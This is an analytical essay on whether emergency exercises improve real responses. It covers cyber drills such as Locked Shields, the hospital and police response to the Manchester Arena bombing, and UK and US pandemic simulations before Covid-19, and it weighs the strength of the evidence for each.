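In a live-fire exercise, a team of attackers tries to break into replica systems while the players defend them. The largest is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has run since 2010. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes the 2026 edition, which involved more than 4,000 people from 41 countries in 16 multinational teams. Each team played a rapid reaction force sent to help Berylia, an invented ally. Over two days it had to defend power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and, for the first time, an election system against about 8,000 attacks. Teams also dealt with legal questions, public communication and national-level decisions.

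Locked Shields is the only one of the four designs whose organisers publish a ranking. A joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first, according to *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026) by LMT, a Latvian telecoms group that supplied seven of the team's defenders. The scores reflect performance against live opponents, not players' ratings of themselves.

Locked Shields results are hard to interpret from outside. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) records that the organisers redesigned the scoring in 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, but it does not explain how teams earn points for either. The redesign also makes it difficult to compare results before and after it. The line-ups change too. Singapore shared the top score with Germany in 2025 and with Latvia in 2026. A good result shows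 that a country can put together a strong team for a date it has known about for months, but its national CSIRT may be much weaker on an ordinary weekend.

The scenario also skips the question of how to get foreign help, which troubled players in the other exercises. Berylia's allies have already agreed to send help when play starts. In a real attack, a government would first have to admit that it could not cope, decide whom to ask and let foreigners into its networks.

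In a smaller NATO exercise, teams won on technical results but were judged to have coordinated poorly. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, at a centre that NATO runs with Ukraine. Ukrainian specialists attacked an imaginary country with power cuts, flooding, a banking failure and AI-generated social media posts. The NATO teams defended the infrastructure in two of three scenarios and narrowly won. But Lt. Col. Yvonne Rotter, who directs the German armed forces' digitalisation centre, judged that their coordination fell short of what a real crisis would need. She said ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Participants also struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. This is one officer's assessment,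 and the think tank uses it to argue for more exercises, but the score alone would not have shown the coordination problems.

CCDCOE's accounts of Locked Shields in 2025 and 2026 describe many changes to the exercise but no changes to any country's procedures. Countries may still have changed their procedures, since each takes its own lessons home. SecurityWeek reports that after the 2026 exercise the centre's director, Tõnis Saar, stressed the need to turn its lessons into real-world readiness.

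The exercise director told SecurityWeek (2025) that the organisers are also working towards a fully automated defending team. An exercise with an AI defender could eventually test whether people notice and intervene when the system protecting a power grid starts doing the wrong thing, which would be more useful for AI incidents.

### Tabletops about who decides

Multinational policy tabletop exercises bring together officials who would have to agree on a response. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, a coalition of governments that the United States convened in 2021, has used them to talk through ransomware attacks. The 2025 ASEAN drill also included one, in which incident responders dealt with an attack on several countries' critical systems. They had to coordinate recovery and "takedown", the removal of the attackers' infrastructure from the internet. Because the players were incident responders,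 the session could show whether technical teams would cooperate, but not whether their ministers would allow it.

Governments have little reason to publish which of them hesitated in such a discussion. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* gives a franker account of a national exercise, in a region with no counterpart to the EU's cybersecurity directive or its Blueprint. The Kuala Lumpur think tank ran the exercise with support from the US embassy. Policymakers, security agencies, regulators and business representatives faced an imaginary four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation in a politically sensitive period. They had to advise ministers in three phases of rising severity.

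Players mostly stayed within their own agency's remit, even though the facilitators had told them they were welcome to coordinate. They started investigations quickly but were unsure what should happen next. Some asked whether the findings would have to go to the Attorney General's Chambers before Malaysia could publicly blame anyone. ISIS Malaysia concluded that agencies which coordinate over days or weeks would struggle with attacks that spread within hours. It also concluded that Malaysia needs clearer thresholds for attacks combining disinformation with damage to infrastructure.

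Neither a contact drill nor a live-fire exercise would be likely to find these gaps in authority. A duty officer can pass on a message correctly even when nobody is sure who may act on it.

The exercise's design is one reason this evidence is weaker than it appears. ISIS Malaysia suggests that the agencies may have failed to coordinate because they have no working relationships or shared procedures, or simply because the players kept to their assigned roles. The situation reports that drove the scenario also did not take account of players' decisions. Teams launched investigations in the first phase but dropped them when the next report did not mention them, so what looks like poor follow-through came from the organisers giving them nothing to follow up. Time was so short that players became absorbed only in the second half of the second phase, and ISIS Malaysia recommends a full day next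 time.

Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman of the Malaysian armed forces warned in the opening remarks that overly scripted scenarios prepare people for an ideal world. A tabletop on authority can avoid this fairly simply if the facilitator is able to write new injects on the spot, so that an agency that opens an investigation gets a result and has to decide what to do with it.

The exercise's theme was cross-border cooperation on AI, but the participating agencies were Malaysian, so they could only guess whether another government would have answered a Malaysian request. The report recommends measures such as trust-building exercises between agencies, but it describes no procedure that has changed. A think tank can suggest such changes but cannot order agencies to adopt them.

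### Companies and rival states

The developer would be an especially important participant in an AI incident because it may hold the only useful logs and be the only party able to switch the system off. Countries that do not trust each other would also be especially important, because the same incident may affect them.

Cyber Storm gives companies the fullest role. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft took part in 2024, and staff from cloud providers sat in the simulation cell to answer calls from customers under attack. They received far fewer calls than the organisers had expected. Some customers had capable teams of their own and may not have needed help, and others had not discovered the attack by the end of the exercise. But many organisations had no direct contact at the provider because they buy cloud services through a reseller. Customers were also surprised by how little a provider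 can see inside their accounts.

AI systems often reach their users through similar chains. A hospital may buy diagnostic software from a small vendor that runs it on another company's model, and the hospital's staff may not know whose model it is or whom to call. The participant list for Cyber Storm IX does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, though CISA has run separate tabletop exercises on AI.

Companies also explained why they might not report an incident. Their lawyers and managers worry about liability and reputation, and players who did report during the exercise received no follow-up, so they could not see what they had gained. An AI developer would have at least as much to lose by reporting, and an exercise with only government players would not include its lawyers' objections.

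More than 100 industry partners contribute to Locked Shields, mostly by helping to design and run the exercise. Some, like LMT, also supply defenders, who practise stopping attacks, but their companies do not have to decide whether to disclose an attack on themselves. In the CSIRT drills, the response teams are the players and the organisations under attack are part of the scenario. The Malaysian tabletop did include business representatives, who were well placed to raise questions about disclosure.

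Only the Asian drills include rival states. China and Taiwan both took part in the 2026 APCERT drill, as did India and Pakistan, and China and India joined the ASEAN drill in 2025. Cyber Storm's foreign partners in 2024 were all friendly to the United States, and Locked Shields is for NATO's allies and partners. The subject of the Asian drills probably makes it easier for rivals to take part, because teams can analyse a compromised management tool without saying which government might have sent the attackers. Politics still affects how participants are named. TWCERT/CC's 2025 announcement lists Taiwan's own team under "Chinese Taipei", and its 2026 announcement lists it under "Taiwan".

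None of these exercises put the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI developers, on the same side of a simulated crisis. The United States was absent from the APCERT drills of 2025 and 2026 and from the ASEAN drill of 2025. A warning between the two might have to go through a third country. Singapore, Japan and Australia are the obvious candidates, since all three took part in Cyber Storm IX and, alongside China, in the Asian drills. But at each extra step another government decides what it may pass on, and Cyber Storm IX suggests that the technical details, which the receiving country would need most, would be left out first.

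## When a real emergency followed an exercise

The public accounts of these cyber exercises stop when the exercises end. To learn whether practice helps, researchers have to study how participants perform in a real emergency, and the best-documented attempt comes from hospitals. In March 2017 health staff in Manchester took part in two exercises with large numbers of imaginary casualties. On 22 May a suicide bomber attacked a concert at the Manchester Arena and killed 22 people.

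Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed staff who had responded to the bombing, some of whom had attended the exercises. They call their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. This overstates the strength of their data, although hospital records and a public inquiry support part of the conclusion.

### Two exercises, a week apart

Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders from the region's health organisations. In the scenario, two simultaneous incidents caused about 400 casualties, many with burns and some children. The exercise tried out a new draft casualty distribution plan. The plan set in advance how many patients, and of what kind, each hospital would take after a disaster, so that ambulance controllers would not have to phone hospitals to find space.

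Exercise Socrates, an operations-based exercise on 29 March, simulated a suicide bombing and a gun attack at Manchester airport, with 187 casualties. Ambulance staff used the draft plan to decide where each patient should go and sent the details to the hospitals in real time. The hospitals then had to sort the patients and plan their treatment.

The bombing came 54 days later, and the ambulance service activated the same draft plan that night. The exercise had matched the real event very closely.

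### What the survey found

Between August and December 2017, health organisations sent their staff a link to an anonymous online survey, and 86 people answered. The researchers had also wanted to study two terrorist attacks in London that year, but only seven of the 86 had responded to those attacks. Thirty-six of the 86 had taken part in an exercise: 20 in Socrates only, five in Elsa only, eight in both, and three in a London exercise.

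| Average rating | Exercise participants (36) | Others (50) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
| Organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.41 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Skryabina and colleagues made 18 such comparisons and found a clear difference only in how people rated their own training. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would remain significant even after a strict correction for making 18 comparisons. The finding is modest, though, because it shows only that people who had recently had more training rated their training more highly.

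The other ratings are more informative because they concern the response itself, and on these the groups barely differed. Exercise participants did not rate their own or their organisation's performance higher than the other group did, and 79% of each group said they had followed their organisation's major incident plan.

This does not show that the exercises were useless. With so few respondents, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true gap in people's ratings of their own response anywhere between 0.23 points in favour of the non-participants and 0.47 points in favour of the participants. Most people also rated themselves highly, which left little room for a difference. (The researchers blame a four-point scale for this, although some of the averages are above 4, so at least some questions must have used a different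 one.)

A survey that compares individuals within the same hospitals will also tend to understate the effect of exercises. If an exercise improves a hospital's plan, everyone who uses the plan benefits, including staff who missed the exercise. The two groups worked side by side on the night, and one interviewee recalled colleagues who had missed the exercises saying they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do.

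Skryabina and colleagues also asked participants whether an exercise had improved their ability to respond. Of those who had attended Socrates, 24 of 28 (86%) said it had, compared with only five of 13 (38%) for Elsa. People often say a training day helped to be polite, so the low figure for Elsa makes the high one for Socrates more believable.

This comparison does not establish that operations-based exercises work better than tabletops. The eight people who attended both exercises count in both groups. When they are excluded, 19 of the 20 people who attended only Socrates credited it, as did two of the five who attended only Elsa. The difference still favors Socrates, but five people are too few to judge a type of exercise, and they were a small fraction of the 108 who attended Elsa.

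The exercises also had different purposes. Elsa was mainly for commanders, whereas most survey respondents had worked in operational roles on the night. A commander who used Elsa to understand the plan might have made good decisions in May without a nurse in the emergency department ever connecting them with the exercise. Socrates also came second, so it was fresher in people's minds and could build on whatever Elsa had taught them.

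### How staff thought the practice helped

The interviews give a better idea of how an exercise might affect a real response. The researchers interviewed 21 people by telephone who had responded to the bombing, 13 of whom had attended at least one of the exercises.

The most concrete benefit was the casualty plan. Hospitals did not have to negotiate over patients because, as one interviewee put it, they "just knew they were going to take ten patients". Socrates had given them reason to believe they could cope with the numbers in the plan. One interviewee said that nobody would have chosen to use the draft plan that night without the confidence gained from Socrates. This is the study's most important claim because it is about a decision that would have gone differently without the exercise, but in the published interviews it rests on one person's account.

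Staff also remembered what they had practised. One recalled meeting colleagues from Socrates that night and thinking, "okay, we've done this. Let's get on." Another panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the card listing the steps for their role and "fell into training mode". That person was unsure whether this would have happened six months after the exercise. We can't tell from the study, because everyone in it had practised at about the same time. Few emergencies follow an exercise so closely. For example, Exercise Cygnus, the UK's large pandemic simulation, took place more than three years before Covid-19.

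A clinician who had learned at Socrates to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries said this changed which patients went to theatre first. Others described a one-way route for patients through the hospital and a better way of supplying blood. These are changes in behaviour, the third of the four levels of training effect. Skryabina and colleagues did not check them against theatre logs and blood bank records, though the changes are specific enough that a researcher could in principle do so.

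Some hospitals had used the weeks between the exercises and the bombing to fix small faults. One interviewee said staff had "ironed out" basic problems in the system and could therefore concentrate on getting blood to patients. The hospitals made these fixes in under two months, probably because the faults were simple and the people who had noticed them could fix them without asking anyone. Only four interviewees mentioned this, while 11 talked about the chance to practise.

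### Is the evidence strong and objective?

Skryabina and colleagues collected only opinions and recollections. People filled in the survey 11 to 29 weeks after the attack, when they already knew how the night had turned out. The survey was voluntary, and staff who thought exercises mattered were probably more likely to answer it. Nobody assigned staff to the exercises at random, so keener or better-supported staff may have been more likely to attend. This is less of a worry because staff who attended and staff who did not had similar jobs and years of experience.

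Skryabina and colleagues acknowledge the risk of selection bias and their reliance on self-report, which makes their phrase "strong objective evidence" even more surprising. Three of the five researchers worked in the emergency response department of Public Health England, the national public health agency, when the exercises took place, although they did not help deliver them.

They also conclude that changes prompted by the exercises saved lives, but part of the support for this is weak. In the published exchange about fixing small faults, the interviewer says the fixes "saved lives", and the interviewee then agrees. The clinician who spoke about head injuries made the claim unprompted, but no one could know from that account which patients would otherwise have died.

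Hospital records are a better test. In *Healthcare system impacts of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing* (2021), Dark, Smith and colleagues traced 153 patients through a national trauma register. Within six hours, 138 had reached one of 11 hospitals in the regional trauma network. Of the 19 patients with the most severe injuries, 18 went to a major trauma centre, a hospital equipped for such cases. Only five patients overall needed a transfer to another hospital in the first 24 hours. Three people died in emergency departments, and all admitted patients were alive 30 days later.

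Dark and colleagues conclude that staff carried out the rehearsed plan effectively, and their figures fit that. The figures are much closer to objective evidence than the survey is, because they record whether transfers happened. But without a comparison group, nobody knows how many severely injured patients would have gone to the wrong hospital under the old arrangements. Three patients died in hospital, too few to analyse whether survival was better than expected. Ambulances took only 59 of the 153 patients, and many of the others went by car to a hospital they chose themselves, which the plan could not control. One of the researchers led Greater Manchester's trauma services, so the team was partly assessing its own work.

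Dark and colleagues also printed the objections of a survivor who disagreed with them. The survivor described chaotic assessments at the railway station beside the Arena, where paramedics treated the injured. The survivor's ambulance crew did not know which hospital to go to and had to wait for directions, then found the way with a mobile phone because the satellite navigation was not working. This is one patient's experience, but it contradicts the idea that everyone simply followed the plan.

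The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, had no stake in the exercises and had powers that neither group of researchers had. Saunders accepted that the draft plan "worked well" and sent patients to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, where staff were ready for them, but he was concerned about how long patients took to get there. The figures from Dark and colleagues support his concern, since half of the patients with moderately severe injuries took more than 234 minutes to arrive.

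Three sources that gathered their evidence in different ways agree that health staff used the plan they had rehearsed and that it mostly worked. It is plausible that they used it because of the exercise, but the evidence for that is weaker. There is very little evidence on whether it changed how many people survived.

### The exercises that did not prevent failures

Outside the hospitals, the emergency response that night went badly wrong, even though the police and other services had held exercises too.

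Armed police quickly established that there was no gunman in the foyer where the bomb had exploded. But only one paramedic was in the foyer during the first 44 minutes, and only three ever went in to assess the injured. Firefighters, who had suitable stretchers, were absent. Police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising hoardings and crowd barriers. Saunders concluded that one of the victims, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with a better response.

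Under the services' agreed principles for working together, their commanders should have met in one place or at least stayed in close contact, but they did neither. The officers who knew the foyer best thought it was safe enough for paramedics, but nobody asked them.

At least one exercise had exposed a similar weakness. In May 2016 Exercise Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre. The force duty officer, the police inspector who runs the first stage of the response, was overwhelmed, and the inquiry considered it a "significant missed opportunity" to prepare, The Independent reports. The same year an official inspector warned an assistant chief constable that the duty officer could become overburdened. On the night of the bombing, the duty officer was again overburdened. He declared a marauding terrorist attack but did not tell the other emergency services,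 according to the inquiry.

Another exercise, Sherman, had simulated an attack at the Arena itself in the months before the bombing, and The Independent reports that Greater Manchester Police played a prominent role in the exercises before the attack. A lack of practice is therefore an unlikely explanation. Saunders found that debriefs had not always identified what needed to change, and that organisations had not always corrected the shortcomings they did find. He called for more practice and for "the right sort of practice".

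The hospitals and the police are useful to compare because they responded to the same emergency, although treating patients in a hospital is very different from entering a foyer that may contain a second bomb. The hospital plan worked partly because it fixed the number of patients for each hospital before the bomb went off, so nobody had to discuss it that night. The police response relied on one busy person to make a series of calls, and an exercise had already shown that one person could not manage them.

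An international warning about an AI system could fail in the same way. If one duty officer has to understand the incident, brief a minister and call five other countries, the calls abroad are likely to come last. An exercise might expose this problem, as Winchester Accord did, but the officer will be just as overloaded next time unless someone takes over some of the calls.

### Cyberattacks on organisations that had practised

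There is no equivalent to the Manchester evidence for cyber incidents so far, but two British retailers have described being attacked after they had rehearsed. Hackers hit Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op in spring 2025, and both companies later told members of Parliament what happened.

The Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that M&S chairman Archie Norman appeared before it on 8 July 2025. He told the MPs that the company had held drills for a cyberattack but that the simulation "was nothing like what happened", according to the BBC's *Hackers tried to 'destroy' M&S, chair tells MPs*. He was talking mainly about the intensity of the real attack. He thought M&S had handled it much better than it would have in 2017, when he joined, but he attributed this to the poor state of the business then, not to the drills.

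The Co-op's Rob Elsey was more positive about practice. He acknowledged a gap between war games and the pressure of a real attack but stressed the value of simulation training, according to a summary by the website Beyond the Vote. The company detected the attack within minutes and blocked access to its systems. According to evidence published by UK Parliament, staff kept the block in place while they rebuilt about 40 key pieces of equipment and restored service after about 14 days. Meanwhile, they used business continuity plans to keep food orders going to the shops.

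This evidence is much thinner than the Manchester study. It does not include when either company held its drills, what staff practised, or whether they later used the same procedures. Those continuity plans are the closest equivalent in either case to the hospitals' casualty plan, but the evidence does not show whether anyone had rehearsed them. Executives answering questions from MPs also have reputations to protect, which gives them reason to say that an attack was unlike anything they could have practised for, or that their training helped.

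The two companies can't be usefully compared with each other either, because they had different systems and the attackers got further into one than the other. A faster recovery at one would be weak evidence of the quality of its exercises. Norman's remark is still worth taking seriously as a criticism of exercise design, particularly if the drills were low-pressure tabletops. But the drills may have helped M&S in ways he did not notice, for example by introducing the lawyers to the engineers.

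### What a controlled study would need

There seems to be no controlled study that follows organisations from a cyber tabletop into a real attack. One is possible, and it would be much easier than studying bombings. An organiser with a long list of hospitals or companies could randomly assign half to do a tabletop in spring and the rest to do it in autumn, so the comparison group would not miss out. In summer, all of them would face the same unannounced drill, and evaluators who did not know which group each belonged to would time the response.

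The Manchester study suggests that the organiser of such a trial should assign whole organisations, not individuals, to each group, because practised staff help their unpractised colleagues and so reduce the difference between the groups.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of participants. Suppose that half of the organisations that have not practised would warn a neighbouring country within an hour, and that a tabletop exercise raises this to three quarters. A trial would need nearly 60 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this very large improvement. The EU has 27 member states, so a trial limited to national cyber authorities would probably miss it. Hospitals, ports and energy companies are numerous enough for such a trial.

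A surprise drill would still be a simulation, and a single short tabletop exercise may have too little effect to measure, even in a surprise drill. But cyberattacks are common, unlike bombings, so if the trial included a few hundred companies and ran for several years, some in each group would suffer a serious attack. Researchers could then compare how long the companies in each group took to detect the attack, report it and restore service.

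## Pandemic simulations before Covid-19 and what was done with their findings

A trial like that would take years, but one emergency has already tested what a government did with its exercise findings. Covid-19 reached the UK a little over three years after Exercise Cygnus, a national influenza simulation, and a public inquiry later obtained the minutes, work plans and emails from the years in between. Hallett (2024), in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, lists 14 key exercises on infectious disease between 2003 and 2018 and still concludes that the UK was ill prepared. (Heather Hallett is the retired judge who chairs the inquiry.)

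### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus was a command-post exercise, in which ministers, officials and emergency planners mostly worked from their usual offices. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), about 950 people took part over three days in October 2016. They came from central government, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, the partnerships of councils, emergency services and health bodies that plan for emergencies.

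The scenario started in the seventh week of the response to a "swan flu" pandemic that would affect up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine that had not arrived, and had begun using its stockpile of antiviral drugs. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the committee that runs the UK government's crisis response. Participants had to consider rationing hospital care according to who was most likely to benefit. The health service also proposed moving patients into social care to free up beds, but local responders doubted that social care could take them.

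Public Health England, the agency that ran the exercise, concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It drew 22 detailed lessons, which it grouped under four needs:

- a single overview of who does what in a pandemic
- emergency legislation prepared in advance
- a better understanding of how the public would react
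- the ability to move extra staff and resources to where they are most needed

Some organisations came to the exercise with no plan, or with one too new for staff to have trained on it. Others relied on people who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. One health message on the exercise's simulated media still told the public that the UK was well prepared for swan flu. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments felt left out of important decisions, such as the release of an antiviral stockpile.

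The shortage of capacity was partly a result of the scenario, because almost any health service would run out of beds with half the country affected. The missing and outdated plans are stronger evidence of poor preparation, because they would have caused trouble in a much milder pandemic. Participants seem to have recognised the problems, since 93% agreed that the exercise had raised important issues and nobody disagreed.

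### What happened to the 22 lessons

In June 2020, government officials reviewed progress on the exercise's 22 lessons. They judged eight fully addressed, six partially addressed and eight still in progress (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), so 14 were unfinished more than three and a half years after the exercise. The number may have been higher when Covid-19 arrived, because officials could have completed some of the work in response to the pandemic before the review. Scotland kept its own count, and eight of the 22 were incomplete there when the pandemic struck.

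The government's public account was more positive than the tally. Hancock (2020), then health secretary, told Parliament in October 2020 that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. *About Exercise Cygnus*, a page by the health department (DHSC), also refers to action on all 22. These statements are compatible with the tally, because officials can act on a lesson for years without finishing it. But readers who saw only the public statements could not have known that most of the work was incomplete.

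Hallett traces how the work stalled. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu, and Prime Minister Theresa May described it as the greatest risk facing the UK. But the minutes do not mention Public Health England's main conclusion, that the country's plans and capability were not good enough. The following month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, due to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies warned that the programme lacked resources. In April 2018 ministers told colleagues there was more to do and promised an update in early 2019.

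The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Many of its staff had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the EU without a deal. After a single attempt to revive it in November 2019, the board next met on 23 January 2020, about a week before the UK confirmed its first Covid-19 cases. The ministerial committee that had asked for the work did not meet after February 2017.

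Yellowhammer explains only part of the delay. The programme had already missed its deadline by the time no-deal planning grew sharply in late 2018, and Hallett concludes that the board would not have finished on time in any case. The board's existence may even have made matters worse, since Hancock told the inquiry that having a board with its own resources had reassured him that officials were dealing with the problem.

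### Who did not see the findings

Public Health England finished its report on Cygnus in July 2017, nine months after the exercise. The report went to government departments, the devolved governments and the health service, and the distribution list included a request for one department to pass it on to every local resilience forum. Only eight of England's 42 forums had taken part in the exercise.

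The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not see the conclusions until 2020, when another organisation's legal action forced the government to disclose them. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers could not learn from the exercise either. The public got the report in October 2020, four years after the exercise and well into the pandemic.

Leaving out the care homes is especially hard to defend. Cygnus had raised doubts about whether social care could absorb patients from hospitals, but officials did not tell the companies that would have to take many of those patients. The companies could have identified homes with spare rooms or enough staff to isolate people, which would have taught officials more about their own plan.

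Exercise Alice, a little-known one-day tabletop exercise in February 2016, simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a deadly respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. The scenario grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its real MERS outbreak in 2015, and they agreed on 12 actions. The health department, which had commissioned the exercise, did not assign any of the 12 to anyone. Officials partly completed some, but they never produced a briefing on South Korea's response or a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation at home.

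The Local Government Association did not learn until autumn 2022, through the inquiry, that Alice had taken place. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed councils' planning. This is easy to say with hindsight, but councils would have had to help people stuck at home.

### Right findings, wrong pandemic

Cygnus and Alice repeated what earlier exercises had shown. Several weaknesses that did great damage in 2020 had come up again and again since 2003:

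| Weakness | Exercises that exposed it | Position when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Care homes and social care | Shipshape (2003), Taliesin (2009), Cygnus in Wales (2014), Cygnus (2016) | Planning for extra demand unfinished |
| Protective equipment | Shipshape (2003), Bennachie (2004), Winter Willow (2007), Alice (2016), Silver Swan (2016), Iris (2018) | National stockpile, but hard to distribute quickly |
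| Contact tracing | Shipshape (2003), Goliath (2003), Iris (2018) | No system that could expand to pandemic scale |
| Isolating infected people | Shipshape (2003), Bennachie (2004), Alice (2016) | No plan for large numbers |

Governments had correct findings in all four cases but acted on them only partly or not at all. Even if officials had acted on every lesson from Cygnus, their plans would still have been for the wrong kind of pandemic, a mistake that no exercise led them to notice.

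Of the 14 exercises that Hallett lists, six simulated influenza and six simulated a coronavirus, so the common criticism that the UK rehearsed only for influenza is too simple. But the full-scale pandemics were all influenza, and the coronavirus exercises simulated outbreaks that specialist teams could hope to contain. For Public Health England, a "large-scale" outbreak of a dangerous new disease meant a few hundred cases. England's four specialist centres for airborne diseases of this kind had eight beds between them. No exercise simulated a new coronavirus that infected millions of people, so nobody had to work out how to test, trace or isolate on that scale.

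Cygnus began in week seven of its simulated pandemic, when the virus had already spread widely and the remaining problems were how to treat the sick and manage the dead. This made it easy to miss the question of how to prevent that spread. Hancock acknowledged in 2020 that the exercise had not been designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways of preventing widespread transmission. Hallett adds that nobody in the health department or Public Health England compared Alice and Cygnus and asked how the UK might stop a new disease with pandemic potential.

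At the February 2017 meeting, ministers wanted officials to consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home, to plan for several types of pandemic, and to look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. The readiness board left all three out of the work plan it drew up two months later. The plan did include the draft legislation, the care system and the management of excess deaths, which had come directly out of the exercise.

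A tracking system would help authorities see which lessons remain unfinished. It would not have helped here, because none of the listed lessons was about stopping the virus. Cyber exercises have a similar gap, since authorities could complete every lesson from Cyber Europe and still have no plan for a misbehaving AI system.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a large pandemic simulation called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, shortly before Covid-19. It ended with a four-day command-post exercise. Nineteen federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part, along with hospitals, local health departments and companies. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus out of China. It was first detected in the United States in Chicago and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000.

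In its after-action report, HHS described several problems that recurred during Covid-19 a few months later. Federal agencies were unsure of their roles when HHS, rather than the emergency management agency FEMA, led the response. States struggled with the procedures for requesting supplies. The country could not make enough protective equipment, needles and syringes, and it could not count on imports in a global pandemic. HHS also found that it lacked the money and some of the legal powers it would need.

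These were good predictions, but the exercise is poor evidence about whether governments act on findings, because they had hardly any time to do so. HHS dated its final report January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case. The Manchester hospitals had even less time, 54 days, but they were fixing faults in their own procedures, whereas no department could build a domestic supply of masks in five months. Planners in Washington also assumed, like the British, that the next severe pandemic would be influenza.

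Timing matters when using these cases to judge exercises. The UK had three years to act on its findings, but in that time an organised programme lost its staff and its deadlines. The US case mainly shows that an exercise held just before an emergency can improve only what people already have the means to change.

### Would acting on the findings have saved lives?

Hallett writes that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had implemented the lessons of past exercises. That is a reasonable judgement from someone who has read the documents, but nobody can measure how much difference the lessons would have made.

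The exercises predicted a good deal, and the government could have found most of its system's weak points in its own files. Silver Swan, a Scottish exercise in 2016, identified problems with distributing and fitting protective equipment. According to the health department's top official, the UK never ran out of protective equipment nationally in 2020, but some places ran short and staff there had to use the wrong kind. The warnings about social care were equally accurate.

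Cygnus also led to at least one concrete change. During the exercise, participants listed legal changes that would help services cope. Officials later worked on a draft pandemic bill, which the government adapted into the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Hancock and Hallett both describe the draft bill as finished work from the post-Cygnus programme, so the link is firmer than the one between BlueOLEx and the EU Blueprint. This lesson was also one of the easier ones to implement, because a small team could draft a bill without hiring carers or buying equipment.

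Planning for a no-deal Brexit took staff away from pandemic work but also brought some benefits. Ministers told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. It also understood its supply chains better and held larger stocks of critical medicines. The pause in pandemic work therefore did less harm than the list of unfinished lessons suggests, though none of this was a substitute for a care home plan.

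It is much harder to show that people died because the lessons were not fully carried out. South Korea and Taiwan are the usual comparison, because both could quickly expand testing and isolate people early in 2020. But they had built that capacity after real outbreaks of MERS and SARS, and they differ from the UK in many other ways. Their success is good evidence for having the capacity but weak evidence for exercises. If anything, it suggests that governments spend money more reliably after a frightening outbreak than after a simulated one. The UK partly fits this pattern, since Ebola led to its specialist treatment programme. Swine flu was mild, though, and Hallett thinks it left ministers too relaxed.

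Estimates are disputed even for a single decision with a known date. The inquiry has suggested that locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, but the former minister Lord Blunkett told the House of Lords that the modelling behind such figures had been debunked (Hansard, 2026). Estimating the effect of an unfinished care home plan would be even harder, because someone would first have to guess what the finished plan would have contained.

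Acting on some lessons might even have done harm. Public Health England recommended a "rapid discharge protocol" for deciding quickly whether patients could leave hospital for residential care or home. That makes sense for influenza when antivirals are in stock. But in spring 2020, hospitals in England moved many patients into care homes without testing them, and people could spread Covid-19 before they felt ill. A well-rehearsed protocol might have sped up these transfers. Following up on an exercise is valuable only if its scenario was a reasonable guide, so officials need to recheck old lessons when a real emergency differs from the one they rehearsed.

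### The remedies, and Exercise Pegasus

In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years. After any civil emergency exercise, the governments should publish a report within three months and an action plan within six, stating which body will take each step. The reports and plans should go into a single online archive. Governments may withhold material for national security reasons.

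Publication would probably have helped with Alice, since an action plan with 12 empty spaces for the responsible body would have been embarrassing. It might have done less for Cygnus, because the readiness board had a work plan by April 2017, six months after the exercise, and the work stalled after that. The Cygnus lessons lacked somebody outside the programme who kept asking about them, as government auditors did after the first Cyber Storm. The inquiry wants reports to Parliament on the progress of accepted recommendations, but only every three years, and Covid-19 arrived little more than three years after Cygnus.

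More frequent exercises would not have solved the problem either, since eight of the 14 that Hallett cites took place between 2015 and 2018. Her proposal for a "red team" of outside experts to challenge the planning of each exercise better addresses the assumption that the pandemic would be influenza. Such a team might have asked why Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic.

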